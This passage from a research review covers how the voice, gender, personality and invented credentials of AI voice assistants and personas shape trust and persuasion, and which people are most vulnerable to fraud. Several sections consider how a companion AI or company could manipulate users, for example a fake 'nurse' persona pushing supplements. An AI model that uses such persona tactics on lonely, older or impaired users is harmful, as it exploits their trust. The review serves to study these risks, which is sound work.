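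Researchers have also tested whether people respond better to a voice whose personality matches their own. An extroverted voice is higher, faster and louder than an introverted one. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) reports that drivers in earlier experiments liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs. A larger study in New Jersey and Pennsylvania had a more surprising result.

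Snyder, Mendu and colleagues (2023), in *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth*, had 401 people listen to a voice assistant give false information about COVID-19 vaccines. They report in the abstract that automatically matching the voice's personality to the listener's changed the minds of as many as 38% of unvaccinated participants. These people moved towards vaccination, against what the assistant had told them.

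According to NJIT's press release, *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests*, 41 of the 108 unvaccinated participants (38%) said afterwards that they would get vaccinated. That figure includes people whose assistant was randomly assigned or self-chosen, so it does not measure the effect of matching. Of the 41, 25 had heard an assistant with a personality similar to their own. Among the unvaccinated participants who believed that the system had matched an assistant to them, half changed their minds.

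The researchers suggest that people listened more carefully to a voice like their own and so noticed that it was trying to persuade them. They had expected the opposite and want others to repeat the study before anyone relies on it. The result also rests on what people in a small subgroup said they intended to do. This finding is a reason to doubt that similarity always makes people less wary, but it does not outweigh the investment game, where people acted on their trust.

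### Voice against text, and natural against mechanical voices

The investment game also compared speech with writing. Based on the same regression results, about 68% of participants handed over their money when they received no message, 79% after hearing one in the standard voice and 83% after reading one. Most of the gain came from receiving a promise, whether spoken or written. Even the cloned voice, at 86%, did not do significantly better than text.

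Schanke and colleagues describe an experiment, published in 1996 by Sara Kiesler, Lee Sproull and Keith Waters, in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with a computer. In this game, both players do well by cooperating, but each can gain by betraying the other. Participants were less likely to cooperate with a computer that had a human-like voice than with one that used text. Computer speech was far cruder then, so the result may be due more to the quality of the voice than to the use of one.

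Speech has more effect when the outcome is belief. *Before buying a voice assistant for Christmas, you should worry about misinformation* (Utz, 2024) reports that people tend to judge information as more credible when they hear it, even from a questionable source. In the chatbot experiment in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, adding a voice also raised ratings of accuracy, but it did not raise overall trust. One possible reason is that a reader can reread a sentence or glance at its source, while a listener has to keep up. If that is right, a voice could make a false claim about a medicine easier to accept without making anyone more willing to hand over money.

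There is less evidence comparing natural and mechanical voices, but it is more consistent. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues describe a customer-service experiment that varied the pitch range of two synthetic voices from human-like to almost monotone. Listeners trusted the livelier versions more. They also trusted a voice less when an added echo made it sound like a machine. The two parts of the work had only 50 and 23 participants. The *Digital Lyrebirds* finding on audio quality is consistent with these results and suggests that repeating the game with today's voices could show a larger effect than the rough clones did.

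None of these studies fully separates the effect of the medium from that of the speaker. *Do You Trust Your Own Voice?*, a registered trust game, is better designed to do so. It compares written messages with messages in the sender's real voice and in an artificial one, so researchers can tell whether speech itself affects trust or only speech that clearly comes from a person.

### Telling a synthetic voice from a human one

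A natural-sounding synthetic voice can hide that a caller is a machine. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested how well people detect synthetic voices in scam calls in *Can You Tell It's AI?*. They wrote four short opening scripts, two threatening trouble with a bank or the tax authorities and two promising a lottery win or prize. Two American men and two commercial AI voices each read two of the scripts, once calmly and once urgently. This produced 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half human and half synthetic.

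Twenty-two people listened to every clip and labelled it human or AI. They were right 37.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They were often fairly confident when wrong. Many listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both kinds of speaker.

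Bhatti and colleagues report a sensitivity score near zero and conclude that people could not tell human and AI voices apart. A score of zero means that listeners called human and AI clips "AI" equally often, which would produce about 50% accuracy here. But accuracy was 37.5%, so listeners must have applied the label to human clips 25 percentage points more often than to AI clips. That is inconsistent with a score near zero and suggests that listeners heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

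The human recordings may explain this finding, because ordinary people reading a script with planted hesitations can sound stiff, while a commercial AI voice is built to sound fluent. The study used only two human speakers, and readers who sounded more relaxed might have changed the result. The safer conclusion is that hesitation and emotion are no longer good evidence that a caller is human. The study doesn't establish that people generally do worse than chance at telling the two apart.

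Practice doesn't seem to make people much better at detecting fake voices. In an earlier study of English and Mandarin speakers by Mai and colleagues, hearing examples beforehand improved detection by less than 4%, and replaying a clip repeatedly did not help.

Spotting a synthetic voice would not necessarily protect someone from the scam. Human criminals use the same scripts, so a listener who correctly decides that the caller is a person still doesn't know whether the call is really from a bank. Bhatti and colleagues also cite research on telephone scams in which people often went along with a call even after voicing suspicion. Their own participants only had to label the voice, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI callers would have obtained more bank details than the human ones.

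Detection in daily life is probably harder still, since people answer the phone while cooking or working. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) study the effect of that kind of mental load in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) study the effect of context. They asked 47 people to mark the synthetic parts of recordings, and varied the instructions, the emotional lead-in and the labels for the audio's source.

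### What a single session leaves untested

A person with a companion app may hear the same voice every evening for a year. The effect of a pleasant tone could wear off as it becomes familiar, or it could grow as the voice comes to stand for a relationship. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign that participants became resistant after noticing the changes in tone, but the researchers observed them for only about an hour. Only a longer experiment, such as the four-week trials of voice chatbots, can begin to show which happens.

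Over months, people also find out whether a voice deserves their trust. The partner in the investment game never broke a promise, and players had only one round. These experiments don't show whether a warm or familiar voice makes people forgive a bad recommendation or feel more betrayed by it. For a company selling to long-standing users, that reaction may matter more than the first impression.

Recordings also leave out the conversation. Belin's "hello", the Mandarin sales pitches and the scam clips were all fixed before anyone heard them. A current voice model can soften its tone when the user sounds upset and time a request for when the user sounds grateful. An experiment with fixed recordings could miss most of such a system's influence.

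Experimenters usually assign the voice, while many companion users choose their own. Snyder and colleagues found that, among people who had customised an assistant, hearing a similarity to themselves made it seem more credible. Someone who chose a voice may be easier to win over than a participant who was assigned one. If so, the laboratory results would understate the effect in companion apps.

Several of these experiments used voices of only one gender. The scam callers and the "hello" speakers were men, and the Mandarin assistants were women. An authoritative tone might have sold more in a man's voice, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, or a friendly tone might have sold less. Testing this would require an experiment that changes the speaker's gender but keeps the words and style the same.

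## Experiments on the gender of a voice or persona

Several research groups have varied the speaker's gender in phone calls, money games, product reviews and written chats. Two ideas about why gender should matter lead to different predictions.

### Warmth, authority and broken expectations

One idea is that each gender of voice has a lasting advantage. Moradbakhti and colleagues note that people tend to see women as caring and gentle, and men as assertive and independent. If people apply these stereotypes to computer voices, as Nass's group found, a female voice would gain trust by sounding warm, and a male voice by sounding authoritative. *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant’s Gender and Self-Disclosure*, a study of phone calls to new mothers in China, links male voices with competence and female voices with warmth.

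The rival idea, role congruity theory, is that gender matters only when the speaker fits or breaks a stereotype. A female voice might do as well as a male one when it talks about childcare, but worse when it argues for military spending. If so, an experiment that averages over many topics could find no difference between male and female voices even though gender affected some of the conversations.

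Earlier results were mixed. In one study that Moradbakhti and colleagues review, both men and women found male synthetic voices more persuasive. In another, where chatbots urged people to pay overdue debts, female chatbots persuaded men more than male ones did, while women had no preference. A gentle manner worked well on men, and a forceful one put off both men and women.

Moradbakhti and colleagues showed 282 people a video of an AI finance coach with a male or female synthetic voice. The coach either acted quite independently or left more to the user. Men felt freer to make their own decisions with the less independent female coach than with the more independent one, and this feeling was associated with a greater intention to use the product. Women showed no such pattern. The result fits the stereotype explanation, but it is based on what people said they would do after watching a video.

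### A phone experiment on political persuasion

Brigham Young University (BYU) researchers tested the effect of gender in live conversation. *The Sound of Persuasion* reports that their lifelike AI callers phoned 4,300 people and tried to change each person's view on an assigned political topic. All the callers had the same written instructions, but the researchers randomly gave each one a male-sounding or female-sounding voice.

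The shared instructions solve a problem with studies of human speakers. Preece explains in *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* that men and women usually differ both in how they sound and in how they argue, so either could be the reason a male canvasser wins more people over. BYU's callers had the same strategy whatever their voice. The researchers also assigned the voices at random, so the people who heard each voice should have been alike on average. Any systematic difference in persuasion must therefore have started with the voice.

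The AI's words still varied from call to call because it had to respond to what each person said. If people interrupted the female voice more often, for example, it might have had less time to make its case. The comparison should include such a difference because it would be an effect of the voice.

Neither gender was more persuasive overall. If the researchers divided the 4,300 people about evenly, they had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is smaller than what psychologists usually call a small effect. A large general advantage for either gender is therefore unlikely, at least in political argument.

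Female voices persuaded fewer people when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, but male voices did not. This supports role congruity theory, but only for women. The overall result can therefore mislead, since a disadvantage on some topics can disappear in the average. The researchers call these penalties important but give no figure for them in their summary, so it is hard to say how much a persuader would lose by choosing the wrong voice.

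A company or criminal who invents a persona can try to avoid the penalty by giving the character a job and opinions that people expect from its gender. The gang in Myanmar did something similar by placing its female persona in the beauty industry. The BYU callers only tried to change people's views, so it is unknown whether the penalty also applies to requests for money.

### A money game with male and female partners

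*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) is an early version of a study the same authors published in 2025. In July 2023, 402 people in the UK played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, for points that earned them a cash bonus. If both players cooperated, they scored 70 points each. If both defected, they scored 30 each. A player who defected against a cooperative partner scored 100, and the partner got the lowest possible score.

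In eight of the rounds, a written label and an icon identified the partner as a human or a bot, and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. The participants heard no voices. A computer chose every partner's move at random, including those labelled human, so the partners differed only in their labels.

Participants also predicted what each partner would do, which separates two reasons for defecting that the cooperation rate alone cannot distinguish. A player who defects expecting the partner to defect may be protecting themselves, which is a sign of distrust. A player who expects cooperation and defects anyway is exploiting the partner.

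Bazazi and colleagues mostly report exploitation and distrust as shares of the rounds in which people defected. Converting their results into shares of all rounds, with human and AI partners combined, makes the labels easier to compare:

| Partner's label | Participant cooperated | Participant expected cooperation | Participant exploited partner | Participant defected out of distrust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
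| Female | 59% | 73% | 20% | 21% |
| Male | 40% | 40% | 11% | 49% |
| Non-binary | 50% | 66% | 22% | 28% |
| No gender | 49% | 61% | 19% | 33% |

Participants expected 73% of female-labelled partners to cooperate, but only 40% of male-labelled ones. Every partner actually had a 50% chance of cooperating, so participants trusted the female label too much and the male label slightly too little. This error matters more for manipulation than the study's headline finding about exploitation, because a person who wrongly expects cooperation may lose out, while a person who exploits a bot does not.

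People also exploited female-labelled partners more than male-labelled ones, and Bazazi and colleagues found the motive to exploit most common with female-labelled AI. But in the combined figures, people exploited non-binary partners about as often as female ones. The male label stands out more than the female one because it led to so much distrust.

People cooperated with AI bots in 55.0% of rounds when the bot was labelled female, 48.5% when it had no gender and 40.3% when it was labelled male. The results for the female label support Bazazi and colleagues' suggestion that giving an AI a gender can make people more willing to cooperate with it, but the results for the male label do not. They base this suggestion partly on earlier studies of genderless AI, which found less cooperation. People cooperated with male bots and male humans at almost the same rate, and distrust was the most common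 reason for defecting against male humans. These detailed results don't support the claim in the abstract that people distrusted male-labelled AI more than male humans.

The game may exaggerate how much gender matters in ordinary use. Participants saw one label after another and knew almost nothing else about their partners, so gender was an obvious basis for their choices. Each partnership also lasted only one round, so participants could not learn from a partner's behaviour.

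### Selling with male and female voices

In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people to imagine that a voice assistant was reading them product reviews. Each person heard one type of voice read short reviews of household products, such as hand soap, and said how likely they were to buy each one. The voices were male or female and sounded like people in their twenties or forties.

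Participants rated the middle-aged female voices as less persuasive than the middle-aged male voices and the younger female voices, by about 0.4 standard deviations in each case. Both differences that Pias and colleagues confirmed statistically involve the middle-aged female voices, so the result is better described as a disadvantage for women who sound older. Pias and colleagues describe it as an advantage for middle-aged men and younger women over the other two groups.

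Some listeners thought the middle-aged man sounded experienced, and a few found the younger woman soothing. Those comments fit the idea that men sound authoritative and women sound warm, although the advantage of female voices seems to have depended on sounding young. Tone had a stronger effect than gender or age. Positive voices were much more persuasive than negative ones, although one participant thought an enthusiastic voice sounded suspiciously like a salesperson.

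Participants said how likely they were to buy the products but did not actually buy any. The combination of age and gender had no detectable direct effect on their answers. The researchers found only an indirect link, in which certain voices seemed more persuasive and people who found the voice persuasive were more inclined to follow the review. But participants rated the voice after the products, so someone who already liked the hand soap may then have called the voice convincing, which would produce the same link.

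In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five randomised field experiments on real customers, with 123,946 automated phone calls. They found no voice that worked best everywhere. The voice's apparent age had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with emotional tone. Plain statements worked better than questions.

The results also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call was on a weekday or a weekend. Dividing customers in so many ways makes chance patterns more likely, so the overall results deserve more weight. With this many calls, the lack of a general gender effect is unlikely to be due to a small sample.

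### When one voice stands for a whole gender

Two voices of different genders also differ in accent, pace and many other ways. If an experiment compares one man's voice with one woman's, we may learn about those two speakers but little about gender.

*Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* illustrates the problem. The researchers made four synthetic voices from recordings of an introverted man, an extroverted man, an introverted woman and an extroverted woman. Then 388 students from a computing course listened to either the two male voices or the two female ones, each reading the same passage for nearly five minutes.

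The students could tell the extroverted woman from the introverted one but heard no reliable difference between the men, even though the men differed more in extroversion. On a seven-point questionnaire, the men had scored 1 and 7 for extroversion, while the women had scored 2.35 and 7. People may be more alert to personality in women's voices, or these two men may have sounded alike. The introverted man also had a noticeable Southern US accent, which could have affected how outgoing he seemed.

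The students rated personality, not trust, and did not have to act on anything they heard. The finding matters for other studies because listeners may hear different personalities in a male and a female voice even when researchers meant them to have the same one.

### Gender in written chat

People can infer a chatbot's gender from its writing even when it has no voice or name. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) tested a menstrual-health chatbot that wrote Urdu in the Latin alphabet. Nobody had told it to be female, but Urdu grammar marks gender, and the chatbot used feminine forms for itself. One woman had hesitated to ask personal questions because she didn't know whether it was male or female, and she felt much more comfortable once it seemed female. This is a single case, but a dishonest system could exploit this kind of disclosure.

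In English, people rely more on style to judge gender. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 US adults each hold five three-minute text chats with an LLM they knew was an AI. The researchers instructed the model how masculine or feminine to be on a seven-point scale, from 0 ("very masculine") to 6 ("very feminine"). After each chat, participants rated the model on the same scale.

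The ratings generally followed the instructions, but people found the extremes milder than intended. When the researchers told the models to be neither masculine nor feminine, the average rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. In the middle steps, women heard somewhat more masculinity than men did.

The feminine chats contained longer replies, exclamations such as "aww" and endearments such as "sweetie", while the masculine ones were shorter and more direct. Participants also judged a model's gender by what it talked about. One rated a "very feminine" model as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts. Some disliked the styles they recognised, calling the feminine style infantilising or the masculine style rude.

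Fadaei and colleagues measured impressions, not trust, but their results show why it would be hard to test in text whether gender affects trust. A model told to be feminine also becomes more affectionate. If users trusted it more, the affection could be the cause, and they might trust a male character who wrote the same way just as much.

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a team that gave an AI event host a male voice and then considered adding a female one. If the two hosts had the same personality, people would choose between them on gender alone, but making the female host warmer would build a stereotype into the product.

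Many users don't think of chatbots as having a gender. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Among those who used an LLM at least weekly, 46.6% saw it as ungendered, 25.1% as more male and 15.7% as more female. The lean toward male may not extend to companion AIs. Bazazi and colleagues cite research in which people saw ChatGPT as male by default, but this reversed when the researchers drew attention to abilities such as emotional support.

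### Gender-neutral voices

If stereotypes cause the problem, a voice that listeners cannot place as male or female might avoid it. Such voices usually have a pitch between the typical male and female ranges, but they are hard to make because many people still hear a gender. In *Nonbinary Voices for Digital Assistants*, a study with 318 participants, listeners heard the non-binary voice as leaning male. *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) reports that people heard Quinn, a gender-neutral voice for Siri, as leaning female, especially while looking at a woman's portrait. A neutral voice may therefore sound female when a companion app pairs it with a female character.

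Using a gender-ambiguous voice doesn't seem to reduce trust in a product much. *Female by Default?* (Tolmeijer, Wahdatehagh and Bernstein, 2021) compared an ambiguous voice with male and female ones in an online experiment with 234 people and found no significant difference in trust. Participants did stereotype the voices, so people can evidently stereotype a voice without changing how much they say they trust it. With only 234 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a small difference in trust.

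Listeners' own gender may matter too. De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing Ambiguity*, played six ambiguous voices to 74 men, 74 women and 74 non-binary people in the UK. Men and women gave similar ratings, but non-binary listeners trusted the voices less and disliked them more. In an earlier survey they describe, however, non-binary people gave especially high trust ratings to a voice designed with non-binary and transgender communities. The 2025 study included no ordinary male or female voices for comparison, so its non-binary participants may have judged any synthetic voice more harshly.

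None of these studies shows that a neutral voice protects people from manipulation. A neutral voice could remove a stereotype that a persuader would otherwise use, but a companion AI could still flatter users, draw on what it remembers about them and try to sell them things.

### Impressions, behaviour and manipulation

Gender clearly changes people's impressions of an AI, but there is less evidence that it changes how they act. A female label made people more willing to risk money on a partner, yet neither gender had a general advantage in BYU's phone calls or in the calls to customers. This is possibly because players knew almost nothing about the partner except the label, whereas people on the phone could also respond to the arguments and the tone. If so, a persona's gender would matter most at first contact, as on a dating profile, and less after weeks of conversation.

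None of these experiments tested whether the gender of a voice or persona raises the risk of manipulation. The BYU callers argued for an assigned view, Pias's assistants read out reviews, and the partners in the game moved at random. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people a male or female companion that mixes good suggestions with some that go against the user's interests, and count how many people in each group follow the bad ones.

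The pairing of voice and user may matter more than the voice's gender alone. A four-week trial linked using a voice of the opposite gender to greater emotional dependence, and other researchers have tried matching a voice's age and gender to older users. Dependence could make someone easier to manipulate, but it does not show that anyone has manipulated them.

Romantic or sexual framing can vary independently of a character's gender, but few experiments vary the two separately. Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, played listeners male-coded and female-coded voices with both sexualised and neutral scripts. Listeners more often chose sexualised or submissive words to describe the female-coded voices, and more often associated the male-coded ones with dominance and positive traits. These results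 show how listeners described the voices, not whether they trusted or complied with them.

Jia and colleagues found that a flirtatious tone was less persuasive than a gentle or stern one in their calls to customers. This is a reason to doubt that flirtation helps in every setting, but it is out of place in an unexpected sales call, and someone who has chosen a romantic companion may respond quite differently. Companion apps that offer sexualised female characters change gender and framing together, so researchers cannot use their usage figures to separate the effects of the two. An experiment could separate them by giving people a male or a female character and presenting each as either a friend or a romantic partner.

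## Studies of older, lonely and cognitively impaired people

The same voice may persuade some listeners but not others to hand over their savings. Warnings about fraud and companion AI often describe older, lonely and cognitively impaired people as most at risk. Most of the evidence about these groups comes from ordinary scams, and only a few experiments involve talking machines.

People can be more vulnerable to scams because they encounter more of them, are easier to deceive, or suffer more from a loss. A retired man who answers every unknown call is more exposed than a neighbour who doesn't. Someone with early memory loss may get no more scam calls but find the callers' stories harder to check. A widow on a small pension may be no easier to fool than anyone else, yet never recover from losing $20,000. A persona mainly affects how easily people believe what they hear, so evidence that a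 group receives more scam calls or suffers more from a loss doesn't show that a persona will sway its members more.

Much of the research concerns elder financial exploitation, the illegal or improper taking of an older person's money or property, whether by a stranger or a relative. *Examining Health and Wealth Correlates of Perceived Financial Vulnerability* describes a population survey in which 5.2% of older adults had experienced exploitation in the past year, and 60% of those cases involved relatives misusing money. Depending on a son to do the banking carries a different danger from meeting a stranger online, so the risk factors may differ too.

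### How often older people lose money, and how much

Older people report larger losses to fraud than younger people do, but they don't necessarily fall for it more often. DeLiema, Langton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* that older adults are less likely than younger ones to report being victims.

Older victims may lose more because they pay more times. To test this, the researchers used records that the US Postal Inspection Service had seized from four mail-fraud businesses. The criminals had recorded who paid and how often, so the data don't depend on victims' memory or willingness to admit what happened. According to the National Institute of Justice, which funded the work, the records cover more than 1.3 million people, and older victims paid more often and lost more. Victims in their 70s and 80s were modestly more likely (9%) to pay again than those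 in their 50s.

The institute calls the conclusion about age definitive, but it applies only to people who had already paid at least once. The records can't show whether an older person who opens a fraudulent letter is more likely to pay than a younger one.

Surveys of the wider population give mixed results on how age relates to fraud, and Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Age differences in trust and fraud*, conclude that researchers have reached no consensus. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* describes a study of 4,661 Americans over 50 in which the younger participants were more likely to experience fraud, possibly because they worried about retirement and took financial risks. Romance-fraud victims are not always old either. The 31 victims surveyed by Cole (2024) in *SCAMMED BY LOVE* had an average age of 52 and lost an average of $133,647.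 Cole found them through community groups and social media, so they may not be typical.

Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey of older adults. The share of respondents who said they had been a victim of fraud in the past five years rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. The wording of the question left it unclear whether a failed attempt counted, so part of the increase may come from people receiving more scam messages.

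The same team tested whether a six-question scale of financial vulnerability could predict fraud. They checked whether 304 people who had completed the scale in 2018 reported fraud in 2022. Each extra point on the scale, which runs from 6 to 18, was associated with 62% higher odds of fraud. Twelve of the 96 people with the highest scores later reported fraud, compared with two of the 103 with the lowest. People with high scores were therefore at higher risk, but most of them reported no fraud.

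Age did not predict fraud in this sample, but only 19 people reported any. The margin of error is so wide that being ten years older could have lowered the odds of fraud by a third or nearly doubled them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that financial vulnerability matters than that age doesn't matter.

### Cognitive decline and a staged scam

Declining memory and reasoning may explain some of the risk that people attribute to age. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* followed people without dementia for years and then measured their susceptibility to scams. Those whose thinking had declined faster were more susceptible. Decline that was one standard deviation faster had about the same effect as being five years older.

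In *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults*, older people also scored as more susceptible, but the link with age shrank by more than a third once the researchers accounted for cognition. Black participants scored as less susceptible than White participants of the same age, sex, education and cognitive ability, a difference equivalent to being 16 years younger. Much of what makes people wary therefore depends on factors other than age and cognition. But the study measured susceptibility on a scale, and people may act differently when a criminal calls.

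In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) observed how people responded to a realistic simulated scam. They invented a government agency, the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", and sent letters and emails about suspicious activity on people's retirement files. A live agent then phoned. The 644 targets had an average age of 85.6, belonged to a long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area and did not know that the approach was an experiment.

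Of the 644 targets, 441 never spoke to an agent, 97 spoke to one but were suspicious, and 106 (16.4%) went along with the story. Nearly three-quarters of those 106 gave personal information, and about 5% of all targets gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. More than half of the 203 people who spoke to an agent went along, so the 16.4% figure understates how well the story worked on those who heard it.

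Dementia was more common among those who went along (14.2%) than among those who were suspicious (4.1%). But it was just as common among people who never spoke to an agent (14.3%), so dementia may make people less sceptical without making them easier to reach. When Yu and colleagues excluded people with dementia, the groups no longer differed reliably in cognition or financial literacy, though the people who went along still had the lowest awareness of scams.

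The three groups hardly differed in loneliness or in how much they said they trusted others, so a questionnaire on trust would have been little help in predicting who would comply. Loneliness may matter more in romance fraud, which offers company, than in a call about retirement benefits. The groups were also similar in age, but almost everyone in the study was very old, so this is little evidence of how 85-year-olds compare with 40-year-olds.

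Some researchers suspect that people are most vulnerable to scams when their cognitive impairment is slight. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* found no average difference in vulnerability between older people with and without cognitive decline, but among those with decline, people who scored better on a test of general cognition were more vulnerable. *Practical judgment in aging* suggests that people with subtle problems still make complex decisions without supervision. In its data, people who had noticed a decline in their thinking scored worst on average for scam susceptibility, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

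If the theory is right, companion apps would be a particular concern for people with mild impairment. They can still install an app, enter a card number and keep up a conversation, and their families may not yet be checking their bank statements.

People with cognitive impairment often have other problems that could also put them at risk of exploitation. *Cognitive Impairment as A Vulnerability for Exploitation*, a review that includes eight studies of financial exploitation, lists isolation, poor physical health, depression and low socioeconomic status. All eight studies focused on older people with impairment, so it is hard to tell how much the impairment itself added to the risk.

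### Loneliness, bereavement and poor health

DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-REPORTED FRAUD VERSUS OBSERVED VICTIMIZATION INCIDENTS*, surveyed 934 people whom investigators had identified as victims of mass-marketing scams. Their average age was 74.7. Lonelier people reported falling victim more often, as did people who answered unknown calls, talked to telemarketers, opened all their mail or bought lottery tickets. Since every participant was already a victim, the survey can help explain why some people lose money repeatedly, but not why they first lost it.

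A related paper by the same team, *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors on the Frequency of Fraud Victimization*, draws on a theory that crime becomes more likely when a motivated offender finds a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Loneliness could make someone a more suitable target, because they may welcome a call, and could leave them without a guardian, because they may have nobody nearby who would ask who it was. A bank that questions unusual payments could partly replace the missing guardian, but it would not reduce the person's wish for company.

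Smaller studies don't consistently find that people with little support are at greater risk. *Characteristics of Financial Exploitation in a Sample of Israeli Older Adults* (Weissberger, Han and Shrira, 2021) compared 23 people who had been financially exploited with 115 who had not. The exploited group had lower incomes and more symptoms of depression, but reported similar levels of social support. Someone with a large family can still feel lonely, so similar support doesn't imply similar loneliness. A group of 23 is also too small to rule out a moderate difference in support.

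Bereavement could make people easier to exploit, but researchers often count it together with other kinds of stress. AARP, a US organisation for older people, describes a comparison of 1,085 people who lost money to scams with 2,195 who encountered scams but lost nothing. The victims had been through more than twice as many stressful events around that time, such as a death in the family, a job loss or loneliness. The researchers theorise that coping with stress uses up the mental capacity people need to spot fraud. The comparison gives no separate figure for bereavement, and people who lost money may remember that period as worse than it was.

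In *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation*, Yang, Hackett and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,918 US adults in three studies. People with low socioeconomic status who also had trouble managing their emotions were at the greatest risk of financial exploitation. Worse physical health, greater cognitive decline and being easier to persuade were also associated with more exploitation.

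These surveys can't show whether poor health or fraud came first. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a review of research on the effects of fraud, found more distress, depression and anxiety among victims in many countries. In Spain, victims reported worse health regardless of how much money they had lost. Being defrauded may therefore cause some of the poor health that surveys treat as a risk factor. But Leguizamon and colleagues cite a study in which depressive symptoms predicted being defrauded over the following four years, which is better evidence that depression can also raise the risk.

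Having been defrauded before is a similarly uncertain warning sign. The mail-fraud records show that some victims pay repeatedly. In the staged government scam, however, only 6.7% of those who went along had reported earlier fraud, compared with 12.6% of those who were suspicious. The difference could be due to chance. It may also be that some people learn from a loss, while others stay on criminals' lists of likely payers.

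### Medical advice from four synthetic voices

Goodman's 2024 dissertation at North Carolina State University, *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, used a lab experiment to compare how 77 adults aged 18 to 30 and 73 aged 65 or over reacted to the same voices. Participants read about imaginary medical symptoms and heard a voice assistant recommend immediate care, an appointment or treatment at home. Each person heard four voices: a younger man, a younger woman, an older man and an older woman.

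Goodman made the two male voices from one recording and the two female voices from another. She made the older versions 12% lower in pitch and 15% slower, and added some roughness. This kept most other features of each voice constant, an advantage over experiments that compare two different speakers.

Older and younger participants trusted the assistants about equally (3.25 and 3.16 out of 5), but older participants said they were more likely to follow the advice (6.07 compared with 5.40 out of 7). This difference is large, at more than four-fifths of a standard deviation.

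Older people's greater willingness to follow advice may have been sensible, since all the recommendations were correct, although participants had no way to know this. Older people were also more selective. Their willingness fell from 6.37 for recommendations of immediate care to 5.59 for treatment at home, while younger people's fell only from 5.41 to 5.20. Older participants were least willing to rely on the assistant when wrong advice could have delayed treatment. Because the experiment included no wrong recommendations, it couldn't test which group would have been easier to mislead.

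Participants trusted the younger man's voice slightly more than the younger woman's or the older man's, but the choice of voice explained only 2% of the variation in trust. Older participants showed no reliable preference for any of the four voices. This is a reason to doubt that a voice of a particular gender or age especially influences older people, at least when they want medical advice.

However, the experiment was a weak test of older-sounding voices because participants guessed, on average, that the "older" man was 43 and the "older" woman 39. The older participants were also unusual, since most were highly educated and they used voice assistants more often than the younger group. About half used a hearing aid or similar device, but this was not clearly related to their trust or willingness to follow advice.

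Participants who felt more similar to the assistant trusted it more, but matching the voice to their gender and age group did not predict trust. Perceived similarity accounted for 13% to 21% of the variation in trust, depending on the voice. Participants rated similarity after hearing the advice, so trusting an assistant may have made them feel more similar to it.

### An assistant called Doctor Li

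Zhong and Ma (2022), in *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults*, found larger differences when they changed the character instead of the voice. They recruited 106 people aged 61 to 84 in Panzhihua, a city in southwest China. Participants asked a speaker scripted questions about food, exercise and colds. They believed it was answering by itself, but a researcher was playing recordings of a synthetic female voice.

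Every participant used two versions of the assistant, which gave the same answers. "Xiao Li" had an ordinary job, and "Doctor Li" had a medical background, with a matching cartoon uniform and introduction card. The researchers also randomly assigned some participants a sociable assistant, which added small talk and encouragement, and others one that kept to the task.

| Assistant | Average trust in its ability | Average trust in its integrity |
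|---|---:|---:|
| Xiao Li (ordinary job) | 3.78 | 3.83 |
| Doctor Li (medical background) | 4.25 | 4.32 |
| Task-focused style | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Sociable style | 4.20 | 4.26 |

The medical title had a large effect and the sociable style a medium one, by the researchers' own thresholds. The title raised trust in the assistant's integrity as much as trust in its ability, so people evidently took it as a sign of good character as well as knowledge.

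Doctor Li's credential existed only in the persona, but one participant explained that "she graduated from a medical university and has experience". A human doctor's title is useful evidence because it takes years to earn, and the doctor can lose it for misconduct. A designer can quickly add the same title and a doctor's coat to a character without making its answers any better.

This makes invented credentials an easy way to manipulate users. A company could have a "nurse" character recommend its own supplements, and users might trust the advice because the title implies medical training, even though there was none. Telling them that they are talking to an AI might not solve the problem, since they could still assume that the title meant the software had special medical knowledge. Zhong and Ma recommend both medical personas and a sociable style to increase older people's trust, but also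 warn that too much trust could lead people to take risks or reveal private information.

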